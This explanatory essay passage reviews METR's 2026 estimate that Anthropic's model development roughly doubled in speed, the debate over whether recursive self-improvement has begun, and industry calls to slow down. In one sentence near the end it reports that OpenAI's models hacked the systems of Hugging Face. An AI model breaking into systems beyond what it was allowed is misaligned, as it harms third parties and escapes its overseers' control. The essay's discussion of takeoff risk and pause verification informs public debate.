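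The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR accepted free use of Claude but no payment.

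METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

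METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. According to the Indian Express, METR was confident that the company had not simply begun increasing its training computing power faster.

There are good reasons to treat the figure with caution:

- Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other companies' models, it got 1.4.
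- The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress on them may exaggerate progress in general. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* also reports METR's worry that 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow years, which would make any later period look fast.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it would help others go faster. That may be true, but it means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

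Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company was progressing only about twice as fast. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, but a large difference would be normal even if the staff were right. If half the time it takes to improve a model goes into training runs and experiments that AI can't shorten, and researchers do the other half 12 times as fast, the whole job takes 54% as long, so progress is less than twice as fast. Yudkowsky discussed this effect of slow experiments in 2013.

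### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

Those who think so start from METR's result. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent it. He pointed out that the acceleration was faster than informed people had expected. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The recent gains are clearest in models that Anthropic has not released, so anyone who looked only at models on sale could have missed the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

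Anthropic's case is more cautious but reaches the same conclusion about direction. Large new ideas in AI, such as the transformer network design, come years apart. Most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, and Claude is already good at this. Even if AI never learns to choose good research problems, people who spend all their time choosing them can direct far more work than before. AI's ability to choose problems might also improve, as its other abilities have.

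Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning a lot of work of a known kind, from goals that need "insight", meaning ideas that nobody can schedule. If building better AI is mostly grind, automating the grind will speed it up a great deal, but if it depends on rare insights, the automation will soon run out of useful work.

Sceptics can accept every measurement so far and still say that this is not self-improving AI, because people choose the goals, judge the results and decide when to train the next model. McCandlish himself said that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The investor Ben Horowitz argued that four conditions for models to build better successors were still unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). Anthropic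 considers it unlikely that its curves will flatten, but admits that they could, either because more data and computing power may not produce good judgment or because the world may run short of chips and electricity.

A twofold speed-up shows that AI can help accelerate its own development, but not whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. A takeoff depends on whether progress keeps getting faster as the AI gets better, with the same people and computers. Anthropic can't easily test this, because nothing else has stayed the same. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company tripled in size in a year.

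On balance, AI is now speeding up AI research, which nobody could have said with confidence in 2024. AI is still closer to UberTool than to the seed AI planned in 2000, which was supposed to understand and redesign itself. UberTool was an imaginary company, described by Hanson in 2008, that would use secret tools to speed up its own developers. Anthropic's staff used its internal models for research, and between July and October the company finished training three models that it had not released by early November.

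Hanson had asked what could persuade an investor to believe in such a company. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion, so Hanson was too doubtful that a company could profit from this kind of loop. His other expectation, that no single project would leave the rest behind, has held so far. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several companies in several countries to agree, because they are all at or near the frontier.

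### From hurrying to slowing down

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to develop AI in "Internet time", as quickly as the Web had grown. He hoped that the owners of supercomputers would "turn a blind eye" when the Institute ran what he called the Last Program. He also had a rule against trying to hold technology back: "Attempting to suppress a technology only inflicts more damage."

Early Singularity advocates had planned to build a self-improving AI, but by 2026 some AI developers were urging caution. In its June report, Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune overstated this position by describing it as urging an industrywide pause. OpenAI had published its own concerns in December 2025. Axios,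 in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), summarised OpenAI's view as that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it.

Verification is the hard part. Anthropic thinks a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo because it uses general-purpose equipment, and that whoever cheats may take the lead. MIRI's researchers are more hopeful because they think inspectors could find the huge numbers of specialised chips. Both may be right, since a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

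An open letter published in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and the phrase became a slogan in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI had already paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

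Ghaffary describes the reactions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Amodei wanted a slowdown and government regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI also favoured a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia thought companies could manage it themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta recommended independent evaluators. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

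Yudkowsky wanted to hurry in 2000 because he thought a more dangerous technology might arrive first, and the companies are unwilling to stop alone for a similar reason, that a less careful competitor might overtake them. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would do little except change who was in front. Amodei's essay appeared during METR's eleven weeks at the company, and the models METR was measuring were improving about twice as fast as those of a year or two before.
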